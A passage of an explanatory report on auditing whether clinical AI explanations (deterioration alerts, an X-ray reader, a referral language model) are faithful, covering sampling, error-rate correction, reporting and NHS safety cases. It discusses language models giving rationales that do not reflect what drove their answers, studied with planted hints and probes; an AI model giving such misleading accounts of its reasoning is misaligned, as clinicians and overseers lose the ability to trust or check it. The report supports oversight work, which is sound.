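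- **Referral advice:** delete the stated reasons from the letter and run the model 50 times. The rationale passes if the advice changes clearly more often than it does on the unedited letter, and if no unmentioned fact has a larger effect.

Each rule involves choices that another hospital could make differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* separates three of them: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. It argues that the setting has to justify each choice. The alert rule tests whether the three main factors mattered, not whether lactate's contribution was exactly 0.14. That seems reasonable if doctors and investigators mostly use the ranking, but it would be too weak for someone who relied on the size of each contribution. The hospital should set its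 rules before anyone sees a result.

### Sampling and weighting

The hospital tests 200 complete rationales from each system instead of all of them, because a clinician has to check that the edited cases are realistic. The referral test also needs many runs per letter, although the alert test is quick enough for software to run on every complete rationale. The hospital draws the sample after the quarter ends so that nobody can prepare those cases in advance. If it can't rerun a case because the supplier has withdrawn the model version, it counts the case as a failure instead of replacing it with an easier one.

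| System | Complete rationales | Passed, out of 200 | Estimated faithful rationales | Faithful coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 5,400 | 170 (85%) | 4,590 | 76.5% of 6,000 decisions |
| Chest X-ray reader | 1,800 | 90 (45%) | 810 | 27.0% of 3,000 decisions |
| Language model | 300 | 120 (60%) | 180 | 18.0% of 1,000 decisions |
| Total | 7,500 | | 5,580 | 55.8% of 10,000 decisions |

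The standard error of the total is:

SE = √[Σ W² × p(1 − p) / n]

W is the share of all 10,000 decisions that have a complete rationale from a given system (0.54, 0.18 and 0.03 for the three systems), p is that system's pass rate, and n is 200. The standard error is 0.015, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 59%.

Pooling the samples without weights would wrongly give 47.5%, because the X-ray reader and the language model supplied two-thirds of the sample but only 28% of the complete rationales.

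Splitting the sample into about 390 alerts, 180 X-rays and 30 referrals, rather than equally, would narrow the margin of error on the total from 3.0 points to 2.4. But 30 referrals would give little information about the language model, whose explanations are the most doubtful.

The estimate also doesn't show which rationales are unfaithful. About 780 of the 5,200 untested alert rationales would probably fail, and nothing in the log marks them. If a family asks about one alert, the hospital should test that alert's rationale.

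### Correcting for an imperfect test

Some faithful rationales will fail the test and some unfaithful ones will pass. Sensitivity here is the share of faithful rationales that pass, and specificity is the share of unfaithful ones that fail. The pass rate mixes correct passes with mistaken ones:

pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

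true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose the hospital's tests all have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

| System | Pass rate | Corrected rate | Corrected faithful coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 85.0% | 92.9% | 83.6% |
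| Chest X-ray reader | 45.0% | 35.7% | 21.4% |
| Language model | 60.0% | 57.1% | 17.1% |
| All three | 74.4% | 77.7% | 58.3% |

The total rises by 2.5 points, but the figures for the X-ray reader and the language model fall. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern. An imperfect test overstates low rates and understates high ones, and with these error rates the switch happens at a true rate of 67%.

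The same error rates give the probability that a passing rationale is faithful. This is 98% for alert rationales (0.90 × 0.929 / 0.85) but only 71% for X-ray rationales, because most of the X-ray reader's rationales are unfaithful and some of those pass by mistake.

If the hospital knew the error rates exactly, the interval around 58.3% would run from about 54% to 63%. But it has to estimate these rates too. Lee and colleagues include that uncertainty in the interval, and in one of their examples a test needed about 200 cases with known answers to narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. If the invented hospital had estimated its error rates from 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful rationales, its interval would widen to about 52% to 65%.

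*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the test is so weak that its sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.55, for example, one extra percentage point in the pass rate would move the estimate by almost seven points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a more extreme case, in which an AI judge reported no failures in a batch of conversations. No formula can recover the true failure rate from that result without independent human checks. If all 200 sampled rationales passed, the hospital would need to check whether its test could detect an unfaithful one. The study also warns against mixing units. A sensitivity measured on single reasons doesn't apply to a whole rationale that contains four of them.

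### Finding the test's error rates

The test's sensitivity and specificity are seldom known, because measuring them requires explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. One way to get them is to build a model to decide for a known reason, then check whether the test distinguishes true explanations from false ones.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this with language models in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edited one copy of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first copy, a good test should score the explanation "she is a researcher" higher than "she is a lawyer".

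Across four tasks and two models, none of the seven tests consistently beat a coin toss. One test, which replaces the written reasoning with dots, picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other on the same task. An error rate measured on one model may therefore be useless for another, including a new version of the hospital's own model. Tests that gave only a pass or fail did much worse than those that gave a score, probably because both explanations often got the same result.

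The editing didn't always work. In a task about capital cities, the edited models assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one in more than half of cases, so some of the "known" answers may have been wrong.

For its risk score, the invented hospital could take a simpler approach and write a formula with known weights, run it on real patient records, and prepare 100 correct rationales and 100 false ones that name inputs with little influence. If 90 of the correct rationales and 20 of the false ones passed the faithfulness test, its sensitivity would be 0.90 and its specificity 0.80. The hospital could also train a copy of the X-ray reader that relies on a visible tag, and give the language model hints that are shown to change its advice.

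Planted cases may be easier to judge than real ones. Angdembay and colleagues gave language models the right answer and told them to write a justification for it. Probes of the models' internal activity could detect these justifications, but did no better than chance on reasoning that human experts had labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on cases where a hint had changed the answer carried over to the expert-labelled reasoning, though only for some models and sources of questions. Hints therefore seem the better way to plant cases for the hospital's language model.

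The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same on the planted cases and the real ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relied on this assumption when it applied a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, measured on 164 pairs of review comments, to 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption among its limitations. The assumption looks doubtful for language models' explanations, because the judge that Angdembay and colleagues tested was much worse on wrong answers. A faulty update that produced more wrong answers would make the test less reliable when the hospital needed it.

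If the hospital knew only that the test's sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.95, the corrected figure could be from 54% to 63%, before allowing for sampling error. The hospital should publish the uncorrected 55.8% first, then the corrected range and the assumptions behind it. If it has no defensible error rates, it should publish only the uncorrected figure and say that the test's accuracy is unknown.

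### What to report

The hospital should report presence, complete and faithful coverage for each system, patient group and month. It should also name the test and give an interval for any figure estimated from a sample. For the X-ray reader, the quarterly entry might read: "Presence 83.3%, complete 60.0%, faithful 27% (95% interval 23% to 31%, uncorrected). Region-hiding test, 200 cases."

The hospital can break presence coverage down as finely as it likes because it is a count, but faithful coverage is estimated from a sample, and the subgroups soon become too small to give precise estimates. If 20 of the 200 sampled alerts concerned patients over 85 and 17 passed, the interval for their pass rate would run from about 64% to 95%. A monthly figure, based on about 67 of the sampled alerts, would have a margin of error of almost nine percentage points either way. The hospital could publish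 a rolling three-month figure and sample extra cases from groups it has reason to worry about, provided it weights them correctly.

The three measures should be reported separately, because a single index can hide a low score on one of them. In the framework by Muhammad and colleagues, faithfulness makes up only 20% of the explainability score, so a system with no faithful explanations could still meet the minimum score for the highest risk tier.

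### What to do about a low figure

The right response depends on where the hospital is losing explanations.

| System | No rationale | Incomplete rationale | Complete but failed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Chest X-ray reader | 16.7% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Language model | 56.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% |

For the language model, the first step is to fix the log. If all 1,000 referrals had a complete rationale and 60% of them still passed, the system's faithful coverage would rise from 18% to 60%. A better explanation method would achieve much less while most of the advice has no logged rationale.

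Failed faithfulness tests are the most common reason the X-ray reader's decisions lack a faithful explanation, so the hospital should try another heat-map method. It should choose the method on one set of cases and measure the pass rate on a new set, because the best of five methods will have an inflated pass rate on the cases used to choose it. It should also report positive and negative results separately, because a "no pneumonia" result may not depend on any one region, in which case no heat map could pass the test.

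If no method does well, the hospital can leave the heat map off the default screen and warn anyone who opens it about the test result. Clinicians then don't see a persuasive picture by default when it is wrong more often than not, though coverage doesn't improve.

Human review protects patients while the explanations remain poor. A radiologist could read every X-ray before a patient goes home because of a negative result, which means about 33 examinations a day at this hospital. The hospital could instead use the AI reader only to decide which X-rays the radiologist sees first, so that no patient goes home because of its output. It could similarly limit the language model to advising on referrals that a written rule can check.

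Replacing the model is the most drastic response, and low faithful coverage alone rarely justifies it. A score of 27% means the hospital can't rely on the reader's heat maps, but the reader may still detect pneumonia accurately, and withdrawing an accurate system could harm patients. Replacement makes more sense when a readable model finds nearly as many deteriorating patients, or when the tests reveal that the existing model relies on a dangerous shortcut, which can happen even if its explanations are faithful.

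### Putting the results into a hazard log and safety case

Hospitals in England's National Health Service already keep safety records for their software. Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use the software, require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. The log lists each hazard with its controls and evidence, and the safety case contains the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither standard covers how to handle explanations from an AI system.

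*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes an Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework to fill that gap without creating new documents. The framework adds explanation evidence at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, controlling risks, and monitoring the system in use. The NHS has not adopted it. The invented hospital could use three of the existing documents as follows.

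| Document | Evidence in the proposed framework | Possible entry for the X-ray reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Signs of bias or unstable explanations, with controls | Heat map may highlight a region that did not drive the result. 90 of 200 passed the region-hiding test. Control: hide the map at first, and have a radiologist read the image before discharge |
| Clinical safety case | Explanations that support the safety argument | The argument rests on accuracy tests and radiologist review. It does not rely on heat maps |
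| Surveillance plan | Changes in explanations over time | Repeat the test each quarter and after every update. Investigate a fall of 10 points |

Gigiu works through a simulated sepsis model. SHAP values show that the model gives too much weight to age and white-cell count and too little to lactate and breathing rate, so it might miss unusual cases. The developers record this as a hazard, add data and retrain the model. They then add new SHAP and LIME explanations to the safety evidence because these fit what clinicians expect, and schedule regular checks for changes.

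In this example, the fit with clinical expectations shows only that the explanations are plausible, and the framework has no separate checkpoint for testing faithfulness. Gigiu acknowledges the problem, treating explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive" and recommending that teams report how stable the explanations are. A hospital that adopted the framework could add a faithfulness test at the validation stage, before any explanation enters the safety case.

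No evidence yet shows that the framework makes care safer. It is one independent researcher's proposal, the sepsis model was never used to treat a patient, and nobody had tried the framework in a working NHS service when Gigiu published it. It also leaves each organisation to decide how much an explanation may change before someone must act. Its practical advantage is that a low score would go to a named clinical safety officer through a process hospitals already follow.

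### Who sets the threshold

In *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) note that existing frameworks are inconsistent about what should trigger action when a clinical AI system gets worse. They call for fixed reporting intervals, results by patient group and agreed responses. Their article is a viewpoint and proposes no figure for faithful coverage.

Muhammad and colleagues set a minimum explainability score of 0.75 for critical systems and 0.70 for high-risk ones, but these minimums are policy choices. When they relaxed the minimums by about 0.05 for low-risk and moderate-risk systems only, the share of 1,000 synthetic systems that passed rose from 40.9% to 49.7%. None of the scenarios included patients, so the results can't show which minimums were better.

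Justifying a minimum of, say, 80% by patient outcomes would require evidence that patients do better when 80% of decisions have a faithful explanation than when 60% do. None of the studies of faithfulness tests or safety frameworks described here measured that. Such a study would be difficult because a faithful explanation mostly helps indirectly, by letting someone find a fault or correct a wrong input. It would also need to separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the extra attention that comes with testing them.

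Until such evidence exists, the threshold is a judgement about acceptable risk. The hospital's patient safety committee should make that judgement with clinicians who use the systems and patients affected by them. The supplier and the team that runs the log can advise but shouldn't decide, since the figure reflects on their work. The committee should set the threshold and record its reasons before it sees the quarter's results.

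Different uses of an explanation may justify different minimum pass rates. A reviewer who looks through 200 heat maps for a shared shortcut might find it even if half the maps are unfaithful. An investigator who relies on a single map to explain a missed pneumonia needs a much higher chance that the map is faithful. The invented hospital might therefore require 80% of complete rationales to pass before investigators may cite the model's factors without testing the individual case. Only the deterioration alerts would meet that requirement this quarter, and only barely, because the lower end of the interval for their pass rate is 80%.

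The committee can also track changes in the pass rate without deciding what the ideal rate is. With 200 cases a quarter, a fall in the alerts' pass rate from 85% to 80% could easily be chance. A fall from 85% to 75% probably isn't, and should prompt someone to check whether the supplier has changed the model, the explanation method or the way the software fills in missing results.
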